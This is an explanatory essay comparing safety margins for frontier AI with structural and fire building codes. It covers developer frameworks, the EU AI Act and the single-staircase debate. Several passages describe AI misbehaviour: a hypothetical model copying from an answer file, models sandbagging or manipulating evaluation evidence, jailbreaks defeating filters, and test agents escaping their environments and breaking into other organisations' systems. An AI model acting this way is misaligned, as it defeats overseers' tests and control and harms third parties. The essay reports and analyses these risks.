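An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* asked for a model to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, without saying how far. The July 2026 edition also gives no buffer size, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. The numbers it does contain define the thresholds themselves. For example, one sign of automated AI research would be a doubling of the rate of AI progress that the company could plausibly attribute to automation.

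Bridge builders once knew just as little, and they used a number anyway. A single factor of safety is crude, but another engineer can check whether a design meets it, which is hard to do with "sufficiently far away". Bridge builders could also see which of their structures had stood for decades. AI developers have no comparable stock of models that came within a known distance of a dangerous threshold and did no harm, so a safety factor of six would be based on much less experience.

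OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides some of the effect of a buffer by spacing out its thresholds. A model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. By this early milestone, OpenAI must have made significant progress on the safety and security work it will need at the Critical level, where a model could fully automate AI research.

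OpenAI has also announced a possible threshold crossing before it had proof. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported new test results for Astra, then an upcoming model. Those results and expert assessments had led OpenAI to conclude that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in cybersecurity. A developer that uses this standard responds once the threshold lies within the range of plausible values for a model's abilities, even if its best estimate is still below the threshold.

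Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, put a similar idea in statistical terms. A developer can check whether the average estimate of the help a model gives is below the threshold or, more strictly, whether the upper end of the confidence interval is below it. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend testing with a larger sample. They also want a margin in the threshold itself. A developer might set it halfway to the performance of a human expert, especially for a model whose weights anyone will be able to download, because the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. They give halfway only as an example and offer no calculation for it, so it resembles the old factors of safety more than the calibrated ones.

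A margin also needs a fixed baseline. When Google DeepMind judges whether the remaining risk from misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other publicly available models can already do. Raman and colleagues warn that this comparison is a slippery slope. If each new model only has to be little riskier than the last, the total risk can keep growing through small increases. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices make biological weapons avoids this problem by using the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers, as an example, to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

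### Forty hazardous tasks

An invented example shows what a numerical margin would have to cover. A developer collects 40 hazardous tasks and decides that a model that can solve half of such tasks is too dangerous to release without more safeguards. The model solves 12 of the 40, or 30%. The 40 tasks are only a sample of those the developer might have chosen, so the true rate could be higher or lower, and the usual 95% interval is about 18–45%. The model would therefore pass even a stricter test that required the whole interval to be below 50%.

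A few months later, someone finds a better way to prompt the same model, perhaps by having it plan each task and check its work. It now solves 18 of the 40 tasks. The interval is about 31–60%, and the model no longer passes, although its weights have not changed.

| Test | Score | 95% interval | Threshold ÷ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, first prompts | 30% | 18–45% | 1.7 |
| 40 tasks, better prompts | 45% | 31–60% | 1.1 |
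| 400 tasks, first prompts | 30% | 26–35% | 1.7 |

In this example, the model's ability corresponds to the load and the threshold to the resistance. Dividing the threshold by the ability gives a factor of safety of 1.7, slightly above the old factor for steel beams. An engineer would then consider the spread. If sampling error were the only uncertainty, the simple formula for the reliability index would give a β of about 2.1 for the first test and about 0.6 after the change of prompts.

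A bigger test does not solve the problem, as the last row of the table shows. With 400 tasks the interval shrinks to 26–35%, but better prompting would still raise the score to 45%. Statisticians can calculate the sampling error from the number of tasks, but nobody has a comparable formula for the gain from better prompting. Google DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk.

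Developers could measure these gains by retesting each old model every few months with the latest methods and recording how much its scores rise, much as the National Bureau of Standards collected tests of steel beams. After enough models, they would have a distribution and could choose a buffer to cover most of it. That buffer might not fit the next model, though. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what a frontier system can do depends on its context, prompting, tools and interactions with other systems. A new tool could produce a bigger jump than any on record, whereas a new batch of steel made to the same specification is usually much like the old one.

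The resistance is uncertain too. The developer's choice of 50% was arbitrary, but the danger depends on whether solving half the tasks would let someone carry out an attack. If the true danger point were 40%, the first test's safety factor would be 1.3 instead of 1.7, and the upper end of its interval would be above 40%.

Apart from sampling error, the factor of safety also depends on how the developer scores the test. Suppose the developer reads the records of the 12 successes and finds that in 4 of them the model located the answer file and copied from it. Counting those 4 as failures lowers the score from 30% to 20% and raises the factor of safety from 1.7 to 2.5. But the model might have solved some of them without the file, so its real ability could be anywhere from 20% to 30%.

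### When the model can recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, whereas a steel sample's strength doesn't depend on whether it is being tested. This makes tests of language models a less reliable basis for calculating a safety margin. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test. This ability doesn't distort the results if the model performs as it would elsewhere, but a model that recognises a test could also deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI uses the word more broadly, for any ability and tendency to respond to evaluations in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions.

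If the model in the example held back on a third of the tasks it could solve, it would solve 12 when it could have solved 18. Testing it on 400 tasks would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Random errors tend to cancel out over many tasks, but these errors would all lower the estimate of the model's ability, which favours the conclusion that lets the developer release it.

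OpenAI's framework offers two responses to sandbagging. The developer can find a way of testing that overcomes it, or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it. The second is a safety margin in the ordinary sense, but to set it the developer must know roughly how much the model might be hiding. If the model could be hiding half of what it can do, the upper bound for the example is 24 tasks out of 40, which is over the threshold. If nobody can put a limit on the amount, the upper bound is 40 out of 40, and the developer learns nothing from the test.

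Anthropic concedes in its policy that it can't make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It wants outside reviewers of its risk reports to understand how evaluations can mislead. It also foresees AI systems doing much of the research behind a risk assessment, and recommends that developers then allow for the possibility that those systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. Civil engineers also have to worry about people falsifying test certificates, but the material they test can't manipulate the results.

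### Margins on safeguards

As its models improve, a developer can permanently lose the margin of safety that came from their limited capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far made it confident they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. Sixteen months later it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Once a model has crossed a threshold, safety depends on the safeguards around it, such as filters on requests and answers, limits on who can use it, and protection against theft of its weights.

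Safeguards need a margin of their own. The load is the effort attackers make, and the resistance is the effort needed to get through. Anthropic defines part of this resistance by comparison with its past work, promising filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers. It also wants its staff to become better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Neither standard sets the amount of effort a filter must withstand.

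If testers try 3,000 randomly chosen attacks on a filter and none succeeds, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such attacks would work. But if the rate is 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Attackers also don't choose at random. Unlike the wind acting on a building, they study what failed and try something else, and one person who finds a method that works can share it with everyone. Anthropic accordingly says that it can't make guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers".

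A second filter helps an AI system as a second cable helps a bridge, provided the two don't fail together. Two filters that each miss 1 attack in 100 would together miss only 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. If the same attacks get past both, they still miss 1 in 100. Holtman made independence part of his definition of a safety layer for this reason. A developer that trains both filters on the same examples has little reason to expect their failures to be independent.

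Raman and colleagues go further and recommend setting some thresholds without counting on safeguards at all. In February 2025, they judged that attackers could get around practically all safeguards with jailbreaks or undo them with fine-tuning, a short period of further training. Their advice means assessing the two margins separately, so that a strong filter can't justify a thin margin on capability. The drawback is that a developer that followed it strictly would have to withhold models that good safeguards might have made safe enough.

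### Tasks with a measurable failure rate

For some narrow tasks, developers can already measure how often a system fails. If a speech transcription program gets 200 words wrong in a random sample of 10,000, its error rate is about 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7–2.3%. This interval treats each word as an independent trial, which is a simplification. Developers can measure the error rate because the task is fixed, a person can check the answers, and they can keep drawing samples from real use. The same is true of spam filtering.

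Mistakes in these tasks rarely hurt anyone, as in Varshney's example of video compression. A developer testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon can count successes on practice tasks but can't collect a sample of real attacks.

A developer can measure some of a safeguard's error rates better than others. It can measure quite precisely how often a filter blocks harmless requests, because it receives huge numbers of them and can have people check a sample of the refusals. It can also measure how often the filter misses attacks that testers already know. But it can't measure how often the filter will miss attacks that haven't been invented yet, because it has no sample of them.

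## How are building codes written and enforced, and do they work?

Building codes apply load factors to ordinary buildings. They also cover more than structural strength, such as how people get out in a fire. The American requirement for two staircases in most blocks of flats shows how the system works, because it was introduced in response to a disaster and officials are now rewriting it.

### One rule, from a fire to a building permit

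In 1860 a fire started in a basement bakery under a block of flats in Lower Manhattan. It spread up the only staircase, which was unprotected wood, and the firefighters' ladders could not reach past the fourth floor. Ten people died, and New York began requiring a second way out that year. This history comes from the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Small Single-Stairway Apartment Buildings Have Strong Safety Record* (2025), written with the Center for Building in North America. Exterior fire escapes satisfied the early laws, but the rules gradually changed to require a second full staircase. Most American codes now require two staircases in any block of flats above three storeys.

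Those codes mostly derive from a model code, a template that has no legal force of its own. The International Code Council, a private non-profit, revises its model codes on a three-year cycle. Committees hold two hearings on one group of codes in the first year and two on the other group in the second. In the third year, the council holds joint hearings on the remaining disputes, and public officials vote.

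For the first hearing of the latest cycle, in April 2024, the director of the Center for Building, together with a planner and a structural engineer, proposed allowing a single staircase in blocks of up to six storeys under strict conditions (Center for Building, *Our single-stair I-Codes proposal*). The text of the proposal, *E24-24* (2026), requires smoke detectors in shared spaces and bans electrical sockets in the staircase, among other conditions. At its second hearing, the committee approved a version that stopped at four storeys. That version allows at most four flats on each floor, according to a summary by OBOA, an association of building officials. It also limits each floor's area to 4,000 square feet (about 370 square metres), according to WABO's *2027 I-Codes OGCV Voting Guide*.

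In April 2026 the officials backed the four-storey version by 86 votes to 34, according to the International Code Council's *Middle Housing Updates, Resources and the Road to 2030*. That version also led in a preliminary count of the online vote that followed. Apart from honorary members, only people who work for public bodies on safety laws may vote online. The council's *2026 Final Public Comment Hearing Results* (2026) adds that they must promise not to vote on any change that would directly benefit them financially. The council planned to publish the new building code in September 2026, almost two and a half years after the first hearing.

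Even then, a revised code has no effect until a state or local government adopts it, as NMHC, a trade association for the apartment industry, reminds its members. Governments can also amend it or set their own rules. Virginia's housing board has advanced a four-storey rule, while Connecticut's legislators approved one in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect, after fire officials objected. Colorado has told certain municipalities to allow a single exit in five-storey blocks by December 2027, and Texas lets its cities allow one in blocks of up to six storeys. In *Single Stairways in Multifamily Buildings* (2024), the International Association of Fire Fighters union and a group of big-city fire chiefs asked state legislatures not to bypass the model-code process in this way.

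Once a government has adopted the rule, its building department applies it. The owner submits drawings, and a plan reviewer compares them with the code, counting the staircases and measuring the distance from the furthest flat to the exit. If the drawings pass, the department issues a permit. Inspectors then visit at set stages to see the reinforcement before concrete covers it and the fire barriers before plasterboard covers them. After a final inspection, the department issues a certificate of occupancy, which the owner normally needs before anyone can move in.

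### Prescriptive rules, performance rules and the way round them

A prescriptive rule specifies how to build, for example with two staircases. A performance rule sets a required result, for example that people on every floor can get out before smoke blocks their way, and leaves the method to the designer.

Codes often mix prescriptive and performance-based requirements. In American high-rises, fans commonly keep smoke out of staircases by blowing in fresh air, which keeps the pressure there higher than in the corridors. The model code requires an engineer to show by analysis that the system will work in that particular building, because wind and outdoor temperature affect it. Seattle's more prescriptive version for single-stair blocks doesn't require this analysis, so it is cheaper to meet.

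The prescriptive version is also easier to check, since an inspector can compare the fan with the specification without understanding how smoke moves. Its disadvantage is that the people who wrote the rule worked it out in advance, for buildings they considered normal. *Safety philosophy of Eurocodes* (Calgaro, 2011), written while Calgaro chaired the committee responsible for the European design codes, warns that designers do not always recognise when a structure is too complex for the standard rules. In Calgaro's view, engineers who use a standard accept the judgements of the people who wrote it, often without fully understanding the basis for those judgements or the limits on their use.

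American codes have an equivalence clause that lets an official accept a material or design the code does not provide for, if the applicant shows that it is at least as good in strength, fire resistance and safety. The Maryland Department of Labor's *Building Code Requirements for Single–Staircase Buildings Study* (2026) found that some local governments already allow four-storey blocks with one staircase as an "alternative building design". Some people read the state's fire code as permitting six storeys in the same way. The clause allows new designs without a three-year wait, but the official has to judge the applicant's argument instead of checking a fixed requirement such as the number of staircases, and two officials may reach different conclusions.

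### What stronger codes have achieved

Florida provides some of the best evidence that codes work. Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992 and destroyed more than 25,000 homes. Investigators blamed poor workmanship and lax inspection as well as the wind, since builders had barely nailed down some roofs. South Florida tightened its rules in 1994, and a stricter statewide code took effect in 2002.

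*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Kevin Simmons, Jeffrey Czajkowski and James Done, 2018) uses insurers' records to compare windstorm losses from 2001 to 2010 in homes built before and after the statewide code. The code reduced losses by as much as 72%, and each dollar of extra construction cost saved about six dollars in damage.

Roofs weaken over time, so the comparison has to separate the effect of the code from that of a building's age. The six-to-one ratio also depends on how often hurricanes arrive. Several struck Florida in 2004 and 2005, and the same straps and shutters would take longer to repay their cost where hurricanes are less frequent. And the losses reflect the code as officials enforced it after Andrew, so they do not show what better rules would have achieved with the old inspections.

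Fire deaths also suggest that building codes work. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Modern Multifamily Buildings Provide the Most Fire Protection* (2025) counted publicly reported fire deaths in American homes in 2023. The rate was 1.2 per million residents in modern blocks of flats, 7.7 in blocks from before 2000 and 7.6 in single-family houses. *Fire Safety By Building Type and Single Stair* (Rodnyansky, 2025) describes compiling such rates by merging the only two large sets of fire-death records and coding every death by type of home and year of construction. Nearly all new American blocks must have sprinklers, while most states exempt houses, so the gap between modern flats and houses is roughly what one would expect if the rules work. But the residents may also differ in age, income and smoking, and the death counts can't correct for that.

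### A modern code in Turkey

On 6 February 2023 two earthquakes, of magnitudes 7.8 and 7.5, struck southern Turkey about nine hours apart and killed more than 50,000 people in the country. Recently built buildings collapsed even though Turkey had a modern seismic code, last revised in 2018, that engineers generally considered comparable to those of other earthquake-prone countries.

For decades, Turkish governments had offered construction amnesties. Under the 2018 amnesty, owners could legalize a building put up without the required permits if they registered it and paid a fee. No engineer had to confirm that the building would survive an earthquake, because the law left that responsibility with the owner. Pelin Pınar Giritlioğlu, of the Turkish chamber of city planners, estimated that up to 75,000 buildings in the earthquake zone had received amnesties. Until 2019, developers could also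 choose the private firm that inspected their work.

Weak enforcement does not explain every death, because many of the collapsed buildings predated the modern rules, and in some places, including parts of Antakya, the ground shook harder than the code required designers to assume. But an amnesty is particularly damaging to a code, because a builder who expects another one has less reason to pay for extra reinforcement, and a buyer can no longer assume that a legal building has been checked.

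### Grenfell Tower

Britain had model guidance, fire-test laboratories, product certificates and public inspectors when Grenfell Tower burned. On 14 June 2017, a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen spread to the outside of the 24-storey block in west London and reached the top within half an hour. Seventy-two people died. Contractors had covered the tower with aluminium panels during a refurbishment completed the year before, and the panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

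The law set a performance rule that external walls had to "adequately resist" the spread of fire. Official guidance explained how to comply, and builders tended to treat following it as enough. But the guidance relied on a rating called Class 0, which concerns a product's surface, so a panel with a thin metal face could earn it whatever was inside. Another passage restricted combustible "filler material", but readers disagreed about whether that included a panel's core.

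In its final report in September 2024, the Grenfell Tower inquiry, led by Sir Martin Moore-Bick, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation. Arconic, which made the panels, held back test results showing that they burned much worse when folded into trays, as they were on Grenfell Tower, than when riveted flat. Celotex added fire-resisting boards to a test wall for its insulation and did not mention them when it described the test to the market. Kingspan, whose insulation made up a small part of the cladding, relied for years on a 2005 test of a version it no longer sold.

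The local council's building control department should have caught the problem but failed to examine the design properly. The inquiry also criticised the wider system, in which councils competed for inspection work with private firms that had a commercial interest in pleasing builders. Government officials had received warnings about the guidance years earlier but had not corrected it.

Each layer of checking at Grenfell relied on the one before. The inspector could point to a certificate, the certifier to a test, and the designer to both, so one misleading test could defeat them all. A prescriptive ban on combustible cladding, which the government introduced for tall residential buildings in 2018, would have been harder to misread, but it would not have stopped a manufacturer from lying about whether its product burned.

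### What the Building Safety Act changed

Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022, which created a Building Safety Regulator for England. Its strictest rules apply to residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Developers of these buildings can no longer choose who checks their work. The regulator must approve the design before construction starts and the finished building before anyone moves in.

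The Act also covers buildings that people already live in. For each one, an accountable person, usually the owner or the company responsible for repairing the shared parts, has to manage the risks that fire will spread or the structure will fail. That person must prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the building is safe enough for its use. For a 1970s tower, the safety case might start with what the walls are made of and how a fire in one flat could reach the next. It would then describe the doors, alarms and repairs that control the danger, with inspection records to show that they still work. The regulator can demand changes if it finds the argument unconvincing. Some AI developers have also adopted the idea of a safety case.

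Ordinary codes mostly apply at the time of construction, so a certificate from 1974 shows only that someone considered the building acceptable then. A safety case corrects this weakness by covering the building's present condition, including any cladding added later. Because the person who writes a safety case has an interest in its conclusion, the regulator needs enough competent people to read it critically. The regulator struggled with its workload from the start. In 2025 its approvals of new designs were taking far longer than the 12-week target, and developers complained that it was holding up housing.

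### Cost, delay and the people in the room

American house builders make similar complaints about codes, and they have a good deal of influence over what the codes say. The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) had members on most of the committees for the 2027 codes. NAHB's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) reports that the association got the outcome it wanted on 85% of the proposals that affected residential construction. NAHB also supported a new "three strikes" rule, under which a proposal that fails at both committee hearings and again at the public hearing never reaches the final vote. In an earlier cycle, officials voting online had revived several energy proposals that had failed at hearings.

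Material suppliers also take part. The Softwood Lumber Board's *2027 I-Code Wins Keep Wood Products Competitive* credits the American Wood Council with defeating a proposal to reduce how much timber builders may leave exposed on the ceilings of some tall wooden buildings. The wood council also sent officials a list of recommended votes (AWC, 2026), and the National Association of Home Builders sent its *2026 OGCV Voting Resource* (NAHB, 2026). The International Code Council requires online voters to acknowledge that it does not endorse such guides.

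None of this alone amounts to regulatory capture. NAHB's 85% success rate could partly reflect proposals that deserved to fail, and it lost some important votes. For instance, the new codes require flood-resistant design on land with a 1 in 500 chance of flooding each year, an extension that NAHB opposed. Committees also need people who understand construction costs and how materials burn, and many of those people work for companies that sell building products. Grenfell shows the danger when officials depend on that expertise and can't test it. Future residents pay for the rules through their rent and rely on them in a fire, but they have no comparable lobby.

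### Does a small block of flats need two staircases?

The dispute over staircases involves most of these objections. In 1860 a second way out compensated for wooden stairs and short fire ladders. New American apartment blocks have sprinklers, self-closing doors and fire-rated walls, but the rule requiring a second staircase remains. Because of it, many narrow plots are not built on at all. Pew estimates that in a four-to-six-storey block on a small plot, the second staircase and the corridor that connects it add 6–13% to the construction cost and take up about 7% of the floor area.

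New York has long allowed one staircase in small blocks of up to six storeys, so the practice can be tested there. The Pew researchers searched fire records and news reports from November 2012 to March 2024 for deaths in those blocks that were built with sprinklers. In the table, an occupant-year is one person living in a building for one year. The ranges in the last row are based only on the number of deaths.

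| | Modern single-stair blocks, 4–6 storeys | All other homes in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Fire deaths | 3 | 465 |
| Occupant-years | 618,000 | 102.5 million |
| Deaths per million occupant-years | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 95% range | about 1–14 | about 4–5 |

Pew concludes that the two rates are the same. But with only three deaths, the true rate in single-stair blocks could be a quarter of the rate elsewhere or three times as high. The comparison group also consists largely of older homes without sprinklers, whereas legislators need to compare modern blocks with one staircase to modern blocks with two. Pew's national rate for modern flats in 2023 was 1.2 per million, so New York's 4.9 looks high rather than average. But the figures cover different places and years, and two of the three deaths happened in a single fire, so the gap doesn't show that one staircase is more dangerous.

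The details of the fires support Pew's case more than the rates do. One victim died in a first-floor flat. The other two, a couple in their seventies and eighties, died after a fire in their own fourth-floor flat, in an illegally divided building. Pew found no sign that smoke had entered the staircase in either fire, so a second staircase would probably not have saved anyone. Even so, zero staircase-related deaths in 618,000 occupant-years is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5 per million occupant-years, and a rate that high would double the present risk.

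Firefighters worry about the rare fire that such a short record may not contain. The International Association of Fire Fighters' *Single-Stair Buildings Increase Risk* (2026) calls the single staircase a "single point of failure" because residents have to come down it while crews carry hoses up. It cites a simulation by California's fire agency in which firefighters entering by the only stairs lengthened the evacuation from 2 minutes 23 seconds to 6 minutes 35 seconds. It also cites the state's *Minnesota Single-Exit Stairway Apartment Building Study* (Baldassarra, Ozog and colleagues, 2025), which traced about 97% of the modelled risk in single-stair blocks to sprinklers that fail to release water. People can still use a second staircase if the sprinklers fail. The National Fire Protection Association's own model code allows one staircase in buildings of up to four storeys, but its *What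 the Pew Trusts Report Gets Right—and Wrong* (2025) calls six storeys dangerous and notes that Pew's data come from big cities.

Both sides have a stake in the answer. Indiana Public Media's *States are changing fire codes to make housing cheaper* (2026) reports that Pew has lobbied for the change. Pew's co-author, the Center for Building, helped propose it to the code council. Firefighters would have to work in the resulting buildings.

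The cost of a second staircase can be compared with the value of the lives it would have to save. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one expected death at $12.5 million in 2022 (Crump, 2023, *Why There's a Legal Price for a Human Life*). Pew estimates that a second staircase in a six-storey block costs $190,000 to $380,000. A block of 24 flats, each with New York's average of 2.43 residents, would provide about 2,900 occupant-years over fifty years. The staircase would therefore have to prevent 5–10 deaths per million occupant-years to justify its cost, which is at least as high as the death rate from all residential fires in New York.

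On those assumptions, the money would save more lives elsewhere. But the calculation leaves out injuries, firefighters' deaths and the possibility of one fire killing dozens of people. Crump describes how dam engineers require a lower probability of failure when more people could die, and Calgaro observes that the public cares more about the number killed in one accident than about the total. England has given such disasters more weight since the fire at Grenfell Tower, which had a single staircase. It set 30 September 2026 as the date from which new blocks of flats above 18 metres would need two staircases.

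The Dutch government wanted to make single-stair blocks of flats safer without banning them, because they provide affordable housing. The blocks had about the same death rate as other Dutch homes, but fire crews had to rescue more people from them, and the government did not want residents to depend on rescue. It commissioned engineers to find the most cost-effective improvement. They modelled a ground-floor fire in a five-storey block and recommended self-closing doors on the flats, which would reduce the risk of needing rescue by up to 76%.

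## Could AI development have a code of its own?

Building regulation in the United States has several stages. Committees and officials write a model code, a state or city makes it binding, reviewers check the drawings against it before work starts, and inspectors visit during construction. By December 2026, frontier AI had some of these stages. The European Union had a written code for the most capable models, but signing it was voluntary. California had a law that held each developer to safety rules it wrote itself. Neither required a developer to get anything like a building permit before training a model.

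### A code that companies can choose to sign

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These extra duties are performance rules, so they mostly leave the method to the provider.

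The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies that sign it a way to show that they are meeting the law. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

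Under that chapter, a company writes a framework for managing severe risks, applies it to each model and reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must define tiers for each risk. According to the text METR quotes, the tiers must refer to what a model can do, be measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. There is therefore always a further tier to serve as a warning, but the developer decides where to set it.

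The Code is more specific about who does what. Its eighth commitment requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. In practice, a board might oversee risk, the head of a model team might own it, a separate risk team might monitor it, and auditors might provide the assurance. Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, fifteen months after the Code, compares these rules with practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a detailed checklist. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because companies most need clarification there, even though assigning them requires no new science.

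### Five months of enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the European market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, among others).

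The Commission started by asking companies for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked leading developers about security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

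Incidents that happened before any release were a harder test. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

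On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January, though officially the Commission had still only asked for information.

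On the official's reading, the Act would work like a building code that applied to a construction site only after an accident there had damaged a neighboring property. Building departments avoid this problem by stepping in before work starts. The Commission might reach a similar result by treating an escape as proof that the company assessed its risks badly, an argument Bloomberg's sources also made. But the Act exempts some research, and the companies could contest that argument in court.

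### The standards that were not ready

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. European lawmakers planned to rely on technical standards for these systems, much as building codes refer to standards for steel and concrete. The Act sets broad requirements, for example on accuracy and human oversight, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the detailed standards. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law.

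The standards bodies missed their deadlines in 2025. Without the standards, companies would have faced broad requirements and no agreed way to meet them. That was one reason lawmakers postponed most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates.

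The delay shows how much of a code consists of technical detail that the law leaves open. A parliament can require accuracy in a few words, but someone then has to decide how to measure a hiring program's accuracy, which applicants to test it on, and what result is good enough. Structural engineers had decades of tests to draw on when they answered such questions for steel beams.

### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

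California took a shorter route with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which came into force in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, among other things, and cover models that the company uses only internally, so the law reaches further than the EU rules as the Commission interprets them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks.

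Neither state sets the thresholds. If a developer promises to stop at a certain level of danger and then carries on, California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, but a developer that carries on without having made that promise has committed no violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is also small for companies of this size, since $1 million is 0.2% of the cost of a model that took $500 million to develop. New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeated violations.

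A law of this kind gives a company's lawyers a reason to make its promises vague. Anthropic, for example, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, alongside its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues chose to assess the older policy because it was more comprehensive. The separation may be only for convenience, but it lets a company keep its more ambitious commitments out of the document it files to comply with the law.

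The approach still has advantages. California didn't have to wait for a standards committee, and outsiders can now compare what a company does with what it wrote in its framework. Before SB 53, a company that broke its own framework risked only embarrassment.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

How much the state laws can achieve therefore depends on what the frameworks contain. Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings:

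- Risk identification means finding the ways a model could cause harm, including ways that nobody has thought of.
- Risk analysis and evaluation means deciding how much risk is acceptable and choosing measurements that show when a model is near the limit.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards, such as security and filters, and checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

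Two researchers first scored each criterion from 0%, for a subject that the framework doesn't mention, to 100%, and two others reviewed the scores. A firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Each of the four headings counts for a quarter of the total, so Anthropic's scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% average 34%, the highest overall. OpenAI came next with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

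The last column of the table shows what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion.

| | Median | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
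| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The twelve companies did best on procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, where ten scored 50% or more. None scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. None promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

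These scores measure documents, so a company with good habits can score badly because its framework is thin, and a company can score well with a detailed framework that it ignores. For instance, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual published report on its testing, despite having committed to share its results. The criteria also cover whether a company has a threshold, but not whether it is in the right place. The assessors had some connection to what they were grading. One of them, Siméon Campos, was lead author on the paper that supplied the benchmark, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

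The ranking is fragile too. Meta scored 21% here and 5% from AI Lab Watch, another group that rates developers on a broader set of evidence. The gap between the last column and the medians is more useful because it doesn't depend much on who came first. Most companies could strengthen their frameworks considerably by copying what a competitor has already published.

### A pledge that its author could drop

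A company that writes its own safety policy can also drop commitments from it, as Anthropic did. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever adequate safeguards were missing. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

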